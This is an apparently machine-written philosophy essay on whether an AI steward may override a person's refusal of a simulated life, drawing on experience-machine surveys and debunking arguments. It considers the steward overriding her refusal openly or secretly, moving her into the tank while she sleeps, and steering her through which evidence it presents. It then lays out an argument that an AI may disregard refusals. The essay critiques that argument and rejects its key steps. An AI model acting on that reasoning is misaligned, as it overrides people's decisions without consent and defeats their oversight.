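# Debunked intuitions and AI wellbeing targets: should an AI honor a refusal of simulated life that stems from status quo bias?

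## The question and the ideas it rests on

The experience machine is a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a device that gives people any experiences they want while they float in a tank, and he asked whether anyone should plug in for life. Most people say they would refuse. Philosophers long took that refusal as evidence that a good life needs more than pleasant experiences, but some later experiments suggest that it comes partly from attachment to whatever life a person already has. This matters in practice because researchers want to build AI systems that promote human wellbeing. Such a system will sometimes predict that something would be good for a person who refuses it, and there may be reason to think that the refusal stems from a bias.

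Suppose Ana has an AI steward, a system that looks after much of her daily life and is meant to promote her wellbeing. Her life is ordinary, with good years and bad ones. The steward offers her a permanent simulated life that it expects to be much happier, and she refuses. The steward has evidence that people like her refuse largely because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

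The steward can override Ana's refusal, openly or secretly. It can honor the refusal and keep looking for ways to improve the life she has. Or it can tell her about the evidence and ask again. Telling her may well be the right compromise, but if she thinks it over and refuses again, the steward must still choose between overriding her and honoring her refusal.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described neuropsychologists who stimulate a person's brain so that it seems to her that she is writing a novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While plugged in, they believe that everything is really happening. Nozick also ruled out some practical reasons to refuse. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out for their sake,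 and he asked readers to ignore the question of who services the machines.

He then gave three reasons for staying out. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. Third, the machine confines its users to a world made by human beings, which cuts them off from anything deeper. He also imagined further devices to fill these gaps, such as a transformation machine that turns its user into the kind of person she would like to be, and a result machine that brings about in the world whatever she would have brought about. These still seemed to him to leave something out. He suggested that people may want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

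In 1989 Nozick revised the thought experiment. The choice now covers the rest of a person's life, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and users forget that they ever plugged in. In the earlier version, users came out every two years, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a reader could refuse just because coming out would be depressing, which has nothing to do with the value of reality. Ana's offer follows the later version, as does her ordinary life, since Nozick did not want readers to compare the machine with a life of torture. He was asking whether life on the machine would be the very best life, on the grounds that only how a life feels matters, and he did not object to a short visit.

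He was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it, and against every other theory on which only how life feels from the inside matters. His argument is better read as an inference to the best explanation than as a proof. On this reading, contact with reality matters to a great many people, and the best explanation is that it really is worth having. The fact that most people value reality doesn't prove that it is valuable because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most people might value something that has no value in itself. The inference weakens if a rival explanation does as well, and status quo bias is a candidate.

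### What would be good for Ana

Whether the steward is right about what is good for Ana depends on what wellbeing is. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme but still describes it as the standard one.

Hedonism is the simplest case. If the steward's forecast is correct, a hedonist has to say that Ana would be better off in the machine and that she is mistaken about her own good. Hedonists' best defense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, starts from the fact that people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it, while people who think reading or games worthwhile in themselves enjoy them more. A belief that other things matter could therefore make people happier even if it were false.

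On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants. Suppose Ana wants to write a novel. The machine would give her only the experience of writing one, and it would frustrate her wish to stay in the real world. (On the same theory, a person who did want the machine would do well to plug in.) Uninformed desires are a problem for these theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who may leave to become a cook or a gardener, but stays because he has no conception of those lives. Some philosophers therefore look to the desires a person would have with full information. Since Ana is a little like the orphan, that version seems to give the steward a better case for putting her in the machine. On a strict reading, though, the person must actually have the desire. If Ana would want the machine once she knew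 more, but does not want it now, then putting her in it now satisfies no desire of hers.

Objective list theories hold that some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. The machine would deprive Ana of real friends and of most of her knowledge about her own situation, so these theories tend to favor her refusal. But pleasure can also be on the list, and enough of it might outweigh those losses. Nozick ended up close to this position. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and he expressly declined to rest his case on people getting what they want.

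How Ana's refusal bears on her wellbeing therefore depends on the theory. For a hedonist or a list theorist, it is evidence, possibly poor, about what is good for her. For a desire theorist, satisfying the preference behind it is part of what makes her life go well. The refusal is also a decision, which she may be entitled to make whichever theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no theory of wellbeing has moral implications by itself. Someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still forbid all paternalism, which is acting against or without a person's will for that person's own good. So the steward could be right about both Ana's happiness and her wellbeing and still have no right to move her into the tank.

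### Status quo bias

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) starts from the standard theory of rational choice, on which only the features a person cares about should affect what she chooses. Labeling an option "what you have now" changes none of those features, so if people pick the option more often under that label, they show status quo bias. One example in the paper is a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years, switched one day to chicken salad, and then ate chicken salad every working day after that. The bias is hard to identify in a case like this because he may just have liked ham.

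To get around this, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students short decision problems in different versions. In one version the student has inherited money and picks among four investments. In the others the inheritance already sits in one of the four, and moving it costs next to nothing. Among students whose imaginary great-uncle had left them municipal bonds, 47 percent kept the bonds. From the neutral list, 32 percent chose them, and when the money sat in something else only 21 percent did. The groups were small, but the pattern recurred across most of the problems, and the pooled results fit a simple line:

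share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it from a neutral list

Thus, if half of people would choose an option from a neutral list, about 59 percent choose it when it is the status quo. Real decisions showed a similar pattern. Only about 3 percent of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a given year. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33 percent of long-standing members were in the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 12 percent of recent joiners.

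If the label only ever pulls people toward the status quo, then of the 59 percent who stay, 50 of every 59 would have chosen the same option without the label, and the totals cannot identify the other nine. The steward has evidence that people like Ana refuse *largely* because of the bias, which is a far stronger claim than anything in these experiments. Even if that is true of people like Ana, she could be an exception.

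Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decision problems in two preregistered rounds, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found good support for the bias in three problems: dividing a road-safety budget, choosing investments, and choosing between college jobs. They found little or none in the fourth, choosing the color of a new car. They suggest, but did not test, that most people know what colors they like and can change a color for free, whereas a new job brings costs and unknowns that participants may fill in for themselves. They advise caution about calling the bias pervasive. It is hard to say which of these problems Ana's choice most resembles. Giving up her whole life for another would be far more uncertain than changing jobs. But she may also have firm views about it, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a weaker bias where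 people had stronger preferences.

The costs and unknowns of a change can be good reasons to stay put, so wanting to keep what one has is not automatically a bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, reserve the term for an "inappropriate (irrational)" preference. They discuss an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 percent declined to swap. The students may simply have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be an error. The neutral term for wanting to keep one's present life is a status quo preference, and calling it a bias requires separate evidence that it is irrational.

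Telling people about the bias may not do much to remove it, either. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students afterward, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but were slightly skeptical that they would fall for it themselves. Ana might well react the same way if the steward told her about the bias and asked again.

### Debunking a belief

Even if the bias is real and Ana has it, the steward needs a debunking argument to reach a conclusion about the offer. Such an argument says that a judgment loses its support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the idea in 2006 with a passage that Sinclair quotes and examines in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. A person believes that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discovers that someone once slipped them a pill that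 produces this belief. The pill would have worked just as well if Napoleon had won. Joyce concludes that the belief now belongs on "the dubious list". He does not conclude that it is false, and Napoleon did in fact lose. Using Joyce's labels, Sinclair distinguishes truth debunking, which aims to show that a judgment is false, from justification debunking, which aims to show only that the person has no good grounds for it.

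Status quo bias could play the same role as the pill. Ana judges that the simulated life would be worse for her than the one she has. If she would have judged so whatever the two lives were like, her judgment is very little evidence of which is better. But this doesn't show that the machine is better, just as the pill doesn't show that Napoleon won. The steward needs a separate reason to think so, and its forecast of happiness settles the matter only if hedonism is true. The person with the pill can also look up Waterloo in a library, whereas Ana can only think again about the worth of a simulated life, because she has no reference book on it. Philosophers also dispute how much a debunking argument can weaken the justification even for a belief.

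### Wellbeing targets

A wellbeing target is the measure or conception of a good human life that an AI system's builders give it to promote. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbot companies offer an optional mode that serves a person's long-term wellbeing instead of winning approval for the next reply. Its intended outcomes include less regret, steady progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose human flourishing as a technical target for AI in general, and want individuals and communities to decide what flourishing should mean.

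A small difference in an AI steward's target could change its advice to Ana. Inside the machine, she would not remember plugging in, so she could not regret it, and she would report being very satisfied. But her beliefs about where she was and who she was talking to would be almost entirely false. A steward that tracked regret and satisfaction would recommend plugging in, while one that gave enough weight to accurate beliefs would advise against it.

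As long as a system only gives advice, a poor target does limited damage, because Ana can ignore a bad suggestion. Anderson and colleagues insist on this safeguard in their proposal, where the user can always overrule the model. The question matters more once a system can act on its own estimate of what is good for people. A steward that runs Ana's finances, home and medical care may not need her cooperation, and then her refusal restrains it only if its builders designed it to give refusals weight. The steward also decides which evidence to show her and how to present it, so it has some influence over her answer even when it is informing her. Better forecasting would make its prediction of Ana's happiness more reliable but leave open whether happiness was the right thing to predict.

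Mistakes would also be very hard to notice afterward. If the steward moved Ana into the tank while she slept, she would wake up believing she was at home and would sincerely tell anyone who asked that her life had been going well.

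## Experiments on why people refuse the experience machine

Any evidence the steward has about people like Ana would have to come from surveys, and researchers began surveying people about the experience machine only recently. Before that, philosophers had mostly assumed that people would refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a list of 28 scholars who treated the thought experiment as a successful refutation of hedonism. Surveys since 2010 confirm that most people refuse the original offer. But the share who refuse falls sharply when researchers change the scenario, and researchers disagree about which change is responsible.

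### People who are already in the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the thought experiment, so that the person is already in the machine and has to decide whether to leave. Someone who refuses Nozick's offer because she cares about reality should want to leave, while someone who refuses it to keep her present life should want to stay.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina, tried this on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy and published the results in 2010. In the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the participant's door, explains that there has been a mix-up and that the participant's whole life so far has been a computer program running in an experience machine, and asks whether the participant would like to unplug. About 24 students answered each version of the story,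 and the versions differed in what the students learned about life outside the machine.

| What students learned about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Only that it is not at all like their life so far | 41% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

The second row comes from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014), in which 59 percent of participants said they would stay in the machine.

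De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have been living, even if it is entirely virtual. His most surprising result is that a rich and glamorous real life in Monaco attracted no more students than a real life they knew nothing about. But attachment to the status quo is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, nearly everyone should have stayed in every version, yet in the first version about half the students were willing to abandon the only life they remembered for an unknown one. The wish to live in reality is an obvious possible reason, though curiosity is another.

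*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that the reversal makes the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias now favors staying in it. A low share choosing reality is therefore no more trustworthy than the high share in Nozick's version. In the first version, students also had no reason to think that reality would be less pleasant. Those who left were therefore not knowingly giving up happiness, whereas Ana would be if her steward's forecast is right.

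With groups this small, one student's answer moves the result by about four percentage points. The results for Monaco and the undescribed life differ by a single student, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 54 percent figure runs from about 35 to 72 percent. The prison result does differ from the others, but people's wish to avoid prison is enough to explain it without status quo bias. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless gives 13 percent as the share choosing reality in the reversed scenario, without mentioning the prison. De Brigard also did not ask his students about Nozick's own version, so his study has no baseline.

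### A scenario without a status quo

Weijers tried to supply that baseline and then remove the distortions in stages. On August 15, 2012, he handed out surveys in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student responded to one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students given Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 percent) chose reality.

In the next version, called Self, Weijers still asked students about their own lives but dropped features of Nozick's story that he considered irrelevant. In the Stranger version, students judged what a man named Boris should do when given the offer. Weijers then designed a neutral version, in which Boris has no single status quo. Boris learns that he has been switching between reality and a simulation without noticing, spending half his time in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly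 all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends, assume that the machine works perfectly, and pick what would be best for Boris himself.

In the neutral version, 54.5 percent chose the machine. Rowland reports 82 respondents, but Weijers gives 77 in his notes, and 42 of 77 is 54.5 percent.

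The share choosing the machine was therefore 38 points higher in the neutral version than in Nozick's. The stages in between suggest that status quo bias does not explain all 38 points, because nearly all the movement in 2012 came from the first two changes. Each of those had a clear effect, with p-values of 0.008 and 0.015. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.) The last step, which evened out the time Boris had spent in each life, had no clear effect, with a p-value of 0.457.

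Weijers found a larger difference in an earlier sample, from 2011, when he ran the last two versions on first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. In the Stranger version, 45 of 93 students (48 percent) chose the machine, compared with 75 of 124 (60 percent) in the neutral version, a difference of 12 points (p = 0.051). The wording differed slightly between the two years. The 2011 students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while the 2012 students read that people only felt as though they did. Weijers has since reported the effect of evening out the time as 12 points, which matches the 2011 sample but not the 2012 one. Together, his two surveys suggest an effect somewhere between almost nothing and 12 points.

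The Stranger version may have already removed most of the bias, leaving little for the last step to remove. Weijers thought people choose more rationally when their own lives are not at stake. However, choosing for a stranger also removes considerations that are not biases. Ana knows what she is working on and whom she loves, whereas Weijers's students had little to base an answer on except how much Boris enjoyed each life. A student could sensibly recommend the machine to Boris and refuse it for herself.

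### Answers that reject the scenario

Some people refuse the machine for reasons that they are supposed to ignore in the thought experiment. Weijers asked his students to explain their choices briefly, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his results. Of the students who refused Nozick's machine, 34 percent showed imaginative resistance, meaning that they did not accept some part of the scenario. A typical example is worrying that the machine will break down, even though it works in the scenario. Weijers attributed 10 percent of the refusals to an overactive imagination, in which people add features to the scenario. Nine percent complained that coming out every two years would be depressing. Some students also cited responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had tried to set aside.

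These categories involve some judgment. Weijers counted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural as overactive imagination, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Weijers accepts that a student's stated reason might not be the real one.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) reports evidence that philosophers are no better than laypeople at following the rules of a thought experiment. Among people who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople showed some failure of imagination. One philosopher, for example, wrote of being unable to ignore a husband and son. Philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the scenario, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. These results make it hard to dismiss the surveys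 on the grounds that students do not understand the question.

Some of these failures would be sensible in Ana's position. A survey respondent who worries about a breakdown is overlooking the stipulation that the machine won't break down, but nobody can guarantee that for Ana, who has only her steward's forecast. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, treats caution about the machine as irrational within the thought experiment but accepts that someone offered it in real life should insist on the strongest possible evidence of its safety. Concern for family is sensible too, because Ana's sister would really lose her, regardless of what survey respondents are told to assume. A steward that used these results to predict how many real refusals are mistaken would therefore overestimate the number.

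### Losing people

People who leave De Brigard's machine may lose everyone they know. In 2011, Basil Smith argued that this loss, rather than status quo bias, could explain De Brigard's results. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, describes Smith's alternative as a rational preference for keeping things of value, such as people and places. Smith's explanation fits the table above about as well as De Brigard's does. Students offered a life in Monaco would have gained money and status but lost their friends, which could be why only half of them wanted to go.

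Smith surveyed people of various backgrounds, not only students, in two countries. In one version, leaving the machine meant starting life anew in reality, and 71 percent stayed. He contrasted this loss with a version in which reality contains recreations of everyone and everything the person knows, so she would notice no change on leaving. Weijers agrees that lost relationships may have made status quo bias look considerably larger in De Brigard's study than it was, but he thinks a meaningful amount of bias would remain after correcting for this.

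The same difficulty affects a reversed scenario that Weijers wrote himself. In his *Trip to Reality*, a philosopher at a conference learns that she has been in a machine all along, and takes a pill that brings her out. Reality is similar but a little duller. Nearly all her friends and family are either in machines or do not exist, and her father is not really the man she knew. A second pill would send her back with no memory of having left. In Weijers's experience of presenting both scenarios, dramatically more people choose the machine in this one than in Nozick's. But a person might well take the second pill because she misses her family.

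Weijers replies that if it is rational to prefer a familiar simulated life to a real one, that helps hedonists, since Nozick's argument was supposed to show that reality matters more. This may be a fair point about hedonism, but it doesn't show that Ana's refusal is a mistake, which the steward's case depends on. Elsewhere he does call it irrational to prefer one's real family to a simulated family that would feel the same or better. But that preference is irrational only if nothing matters except how life feels, which is the view the experience machine was meant to test.

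Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He asked 140 American online workers to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in the year 2062. Life in the machine would be vastly more enjoyable and free of health problems. It would include no real people, but the user would meet enhanced versions of all her favorite people. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42 percent said that they should accept and 58 percent that they should not. Another 101 workers read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the respondent did. In this group, 68 percent accepted and 32 percent refused.

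If the two groups were otherwise alike, somewhat under half of the original refusals depended on having family and friends still in reality. In 2019 Weijers took this to mean that reality matters less than people do. Another reading is closer to Nozick's view. Even in the first version, the machine offered enhanced copies of everyone the respondent cared about, so anyone who refused because of her family wanted the originals rather than very convincing copies, which means she cared about something beyond experience. The added detail may also have worked as a recommendation, since a machine that everyone you trust has chosen probably seems safer.

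Weijers suggests that some of the 32 percent who refused even when their families had gone may care about reality as such, but others may want the chance to form new relationships with real people, or to stay in a familiar place. He proposed further scenarios to distinguish attachment to people from attachment to places, but presented them as thought experiments without survey results.

Surprisingly, 42 percent of respondents accepted the offer in the first version, which Weijers describes as basically a clean version of Nozick's original, compared with 16 percent of his students in 2012. Respondents were still choosing whether to leave their own lives, so the status quo had not been removed. The two groups differed in age and country, and the newer story left out the return to the tank every two years and added freedom from ill health. Whatever the reason for the gap, the steward has no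 single refusal rate to start from.

Weijers also looked for differences between individuals. In the first version, people were less likely to refuse if they were more interested in virtual reality, had felt more depressed in the past week, or scored higher on a measure of closed-mindedness. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for interest in virtual reality was associated with about 37 percent lower odds of refusing. He warned that he had tried many variables without correcting for the number of tests, and called this "fishing". In the version where family and friends were in machines, interest in virtual reality and depression no longer predicted the answer, but people with more supportive relationships were more likely to plug in, perhaps because they had more to get back. If results like these hold up, a figure for people in general could be quite wrong for Ana.

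### Whether reality counts at all

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven published a survey that replaced the machine with a pill. Of their respondents, 29 percent accepted a short version of the machine and 53 percent accepted the pill. This difference doesn't show whether people refuse the machine because they care about reality or because they are attached to the status quo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill only makes people feel better. They go on seeing the world as it is and living among real people, so someone who cares about reality can consistently take the pill and refuse the machine. But the pill is also more familiar than a tank and disrupts a person's life much less, so someone attached to the status quo could make the same choices.

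Rowland tried to isolate the effect of reality on people's choices by making the two lives equally happy. He recruited 81 people online and adapted the neutral story about Boris. Boris has again spent half his life in the machine, but this time he has had half of his enjoyable experiences in each life, and he knows that he will be just as happy in either. He has to make an active choice, because he will die if he chooses neither. Seventy-three respondents said that he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

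A hedonist should say that the choice makes no difference, but Rowland's survey did not offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland discusses the problem in a note. He had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, while most said something about reality mattering in itself. He adds that indifferent people would be expected to choose each option about equally often. On that assumption, even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, only about eight of the 73 would be too, leaving 65 of 81, or 80 percent, with a genuine preference for reality.

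This is a reasonable defense, but indifferent people may not choose at random. In *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) argue that when two options are the same except that one includes a free extra good, the extra interferes with people's judgment. They call this the freebie problem. Someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters still has a slight reason to choose reality, since Boris loses nothing by it. So Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much.

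Rowland suggests that many people hold a view he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, on which reality is good for us but pleasure counts for more. He thinks this also explains De Brigard's results, in which far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. The same view would explain, without appealing to bias, how most people could prefer the machine for Boris when it is much more enjoyable and prefer reality when it is not. If Ana holds such a view, a happy enough simulated life could be better for her by her own standards. But the surveys do not measure how happy it would have to be, and her refusal is some evidence that this offer falls short.

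More recent work has not settled the matter. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, studied how ordinary people use terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that the use of all these terms depended far more on a person's psychological state than on external conditions. This is in tension with the idea that most people think a simulated life is a bad one. The findings could fit together if people who refuse the machine are not thinking only about their own wellbeing. They may want to write a real novel, or be there for a friend, whether or not they think it makes their lives go better. In that case Ana's refusal would be weak evidence about her wellbeing but could still express something she wants very much.

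In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) returns to his reversed scenario and argues that both status quo bias and risk aversion may influence the refusal. He compares the machine with Second Life, an online virtual world where some users find meaning and fulfillment. The comparison shows that people can value simulated experiences. Unlike Ana, however, users of Second Life know they are in a virtual world, meet real people there and can log out.

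Another approach replaces the imaginary machine with a small choice that has real consequences. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered an experiment in which participants choose between two objects for another participant, called Alex. Alex prefers one of the objects, and participants can satisfy that preference without changing what Alex believes. This tests whether people think getting what you want is good for you even if you never find out. It also avoids asking anyone to imagine giving up a whole life, though choosing between two objects is very different from Ana's decision.

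### How many refusals would change

If Weijers's 2012 figures are accurate, about 84 percent of people choose reality in Nozick's version and about 45 percent do in the neutral version. Different students answered the two versions, so nobody knows exactly how many would have chosen reality in both, but the percentages imply that it is between about 29 and 45 percent.

Imagine 100 people who answer both versions. In Nozick's version 84 of them refuse the machine and 16 accept it. In the neutral version 45 choose reality for Boris. The overlap is largest if all 45 are among the 84 refusers. It is smallest if all 16 people who would plug in themselves nonetheless choose reality for Boris, which leaves only 29 refusers who do the same. As shares of the 84 refusers:

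largest share choosing reality in both versions = 45 ÷ 84 ≈ 54 percent

smallest share choosing reality in both versions = (84 + 45 − 100) ÷ 84 ≈ 35 percent

Roughly 46 to 65 percent of refusers would therefore switch to the machine in the neutral version. The higher figure holds only if everyone who wanted the machine for herself would advise Boris against it, which would be odd. If nobody would do that, the figure is 46 percent.

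The calculation assumes that the two groups of students came from the same population, which is plausible, since they were in the same four classes. It also ignores sampling error. With 77 respondents, the true figure behind the 45 percent could easily be anywhere from 35 to 57 percent. The assumption that the two questions are comparable is more doubtful. One is whether you would plug in, and the other is what is best for a stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine, so people can answer them differently without contradicting themselves.

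Not everyone who switches shows status quo bias, because the neutral version also removes the worry about breakdowns, the duties to other people and the respondent's own attachments. In 2012, the step that only evened out Boris's time in each life made almost no difference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments on ordinary decisions give another rough check. The line they fitted to their results predicts that an option chosen by 45 percent of people from a neutral list will attract about 55 percent when it is the status quo. That accounts for about 10 of the 38 points between Weijers's two versions. The bias could be stronger when a whole life is at stake, but that would need evidence. It could also affect people who never switch, by making them surer of an answer they would have given anyway.

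Even if the steward knew that exactly half of refusers would switch, it could not tell which half Ana was in. It could learn more by putting several versions of the scenario to her, much as Löhr did with philosophers. If she chose reality for herself, for Boris and in the reversed scenario, there would be little reason to attribute her refusal to status quo bias. If her answers changed, the steward would know that something other than the value of reality was affecting them, but it would still have to find out whether that was a bias or, for example, her love for her sister.

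Smith objects more generally that surveys cannot test the thought experiment at all, because respondents cannot put themselves in the frame of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this is an advantage, since people who are not under pressure are likely to judge more rationally. That is a good answer if the aim is to find out what is valuable, but Smith's objection has more force for the steward, who wants to know why one woman is refusing an actual offer.

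The experiments give fairly good evidence that many people's answers depend on things other than the value of reality, and some evidence that attachment to their present life is one of them. The claim that they show the refusal to be status quo bias is therefore much too strong, and they do not support the steward's belief that people like Ana refuse largely because of a bias. To support it, researchers would need to give the same people several versions of the scenario, keep their relationships and expected happiness constant, and change only which life they already have.

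## What a debunking argument can take away from a refusal

Suppose that better experiments did show that people like Ana refuse mainly because of status quo bias, and that the steward also had good evidence about Ana herself. It might then argue as follows:

1. Ana refuses the simulated life because of status quo bias.
2. Status quo bias would have led her to refuse whether or not the simulated life was better for her.
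3. So her refusal is no evidence that the simulated life would be worse for her.
4. The simulated life would be much happier, which is good evidence that it would be better for her.
5. A preference that comes from a bias does not count toward a person's wellbeing, so frustrating it costs her nothing.
6. So the simulated life would probably be better for her.
7. An AI system may disregard a refusal when doing so would probably make the person better off.
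8. So the steward may disregard Ana's refusal.

The debunking argument goes no further than step 3, because it applies to Ana's refusal only as evidence about which life is better. The steward needs step 5 to dismiss her refusal as a preference and step 7 to dismiss it as a decision, and discovering a bias doesn't establish either step.

### The refusal as evidence

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the general pattern behind the first three steps. One premise identifies the cause of a belief, and the other is that this cause does not track the truth. If both are true, the belief is unjustified, as in the case of the Waterloo pill.

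Kahane sets a high standard for the premise about causes. Every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth, so a debunking argument works only if nothing that tracks the truth also shaped the belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Ana may have recoiled from the tank at first because it was strange, then thought about her sister and her novel and found good reasons to stay. If those reasons now sustain her refusal, the bias explains only how it began, but if the bias also made the reasons look better than they are, the debunking argument still applies. The steward would find it hard to tell these cases apart. Nebel (2015) offers a partial check in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. A preference probably shows status quo bias if the person would lose it on learning that the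 outcome was not the status quo.

A bias that explains only some refusals weakens the evidence without destroying it. To take invented numbers, suppose that 60 percent of people refuse out of bias whatever the truth is. The other 40 percent judge the offer on its merits and get it right three times out of four. Then:

chance of a refusal if the simulated life is worse = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90

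chance of a refusal if the simulated life is better = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

Someone who starts with even odds and then learns that Ana refuses should put the chance that the simulated life is worse at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.70), or about 56 percent. If nobody were biased, the figure would be 75 percent. If everybody refused out of bias, it would be 50 percent, the starting figure, so in this example bias cannot bring it below 50 percent.

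A debunking argument provides what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief. It doesn't support the opposite belief, as a rebutting defeater would. Kahane says it can at most improve the opposite view's standing by comparison. If the steward already had good evidence in favor of the machine, which the debunking argument can't supply, and Ana's refusal was the only evidence against it, then debunking the refusal would leave only the evidence in the machine's favor.

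The steward cannot get it from reversed scenarios, since the bias there favors staying in the machine. Kahane notes, more generally, that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. The bias also limits what the steward could learn by moving Ana first and asking her later. If she found out where she was and said she wanted to stay, she would again be choosing the life she already had.

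### The hedonist's case

Hedonists have a better source of evidence. Rowland lists two hedonists, the utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, among those who think that status quo bias and similar distortions make intuitions about Nozick's machine untrustworthy. De Lazari-Radek recalls in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* that she and Singer also argued in a 2014 book that pleasure is the only right thing to aim at.

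A hedonist can combine these two claims into a strong case for the machine. Almost everyone agrees that happiness is good for people, and the dispute is about whether anything else is. The evidence that something else matters consists largely of intuitions like Ana's, and these have debunking explanations. Status quo bias may explain why people refuse the machine. Roger Crisp has suggested that people value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that did so fared better than others. The agreement among philosophers about Nozick's example may also be misleading. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's point that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of them become philosophers.

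On this view, a person feeling pleasure can simply notice that it is good, so the value of pleasure does not depend on intuitions about imaginary cases. Katz (2008) finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit this apparent perception as some philosophers have tried to discredit moral judgments. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu goes further. He treats introspection as a reliable way to learn what experiences are like, including that pleasure is good. He argues that other sources of moral belief are unreliable because people have disagreed so widely, even about whether genocide is permissible. If so, the steward's forecast of happiness is the only good evidence left about which life is better for Ana. Replying that reality may matter for some undiscovered reason would not help. Kahane himself asks why anyone should look for a new justification once the intuition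 behind a belief has lost its force.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that an intuition is reliable only if there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that does not track the truth. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that beliefs about pleasure and pain fail this condition too. Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad, since an animal that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied that if every theory of wellbeing has a debunking explanation, this shows only that no theory has the advantage of being immune. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they all think he is great because they were brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than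 go back to their disagreement.

The hedonist can appeal to introspection, which does seem different from an intuition about a tank. But *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes the strength of people's belief that pleasure is good from the source of that belief. The belief may be unusually strong without having a uniquely trustworthy source. And even if pleasure is good, it doesn't follow that nothing else is. Ana can learn by introspection how happiness feels, but that doesn't settle whether it also matters that her friends are real.

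The hedonist has to decide which explanations can debunk an intuition. Allowing evolutionary explanations threatens the value of pleasure along with everything else. Allowing only status quo bias protects pleasure, but it also protects any evidence for the value of reality that does not involve a status quo. One example is Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, who dies believing that he had a loving wife, adoring children and a thriving business. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were using him and his partner was robbing the firm. Most people think he had a worse life than a man who felt the same but whose beliefs were true. Weijers attributes the refusal of Nozick's machine to status quo bias, but he accepts that this case seems free of it and says that hedonism is "not magically saved".

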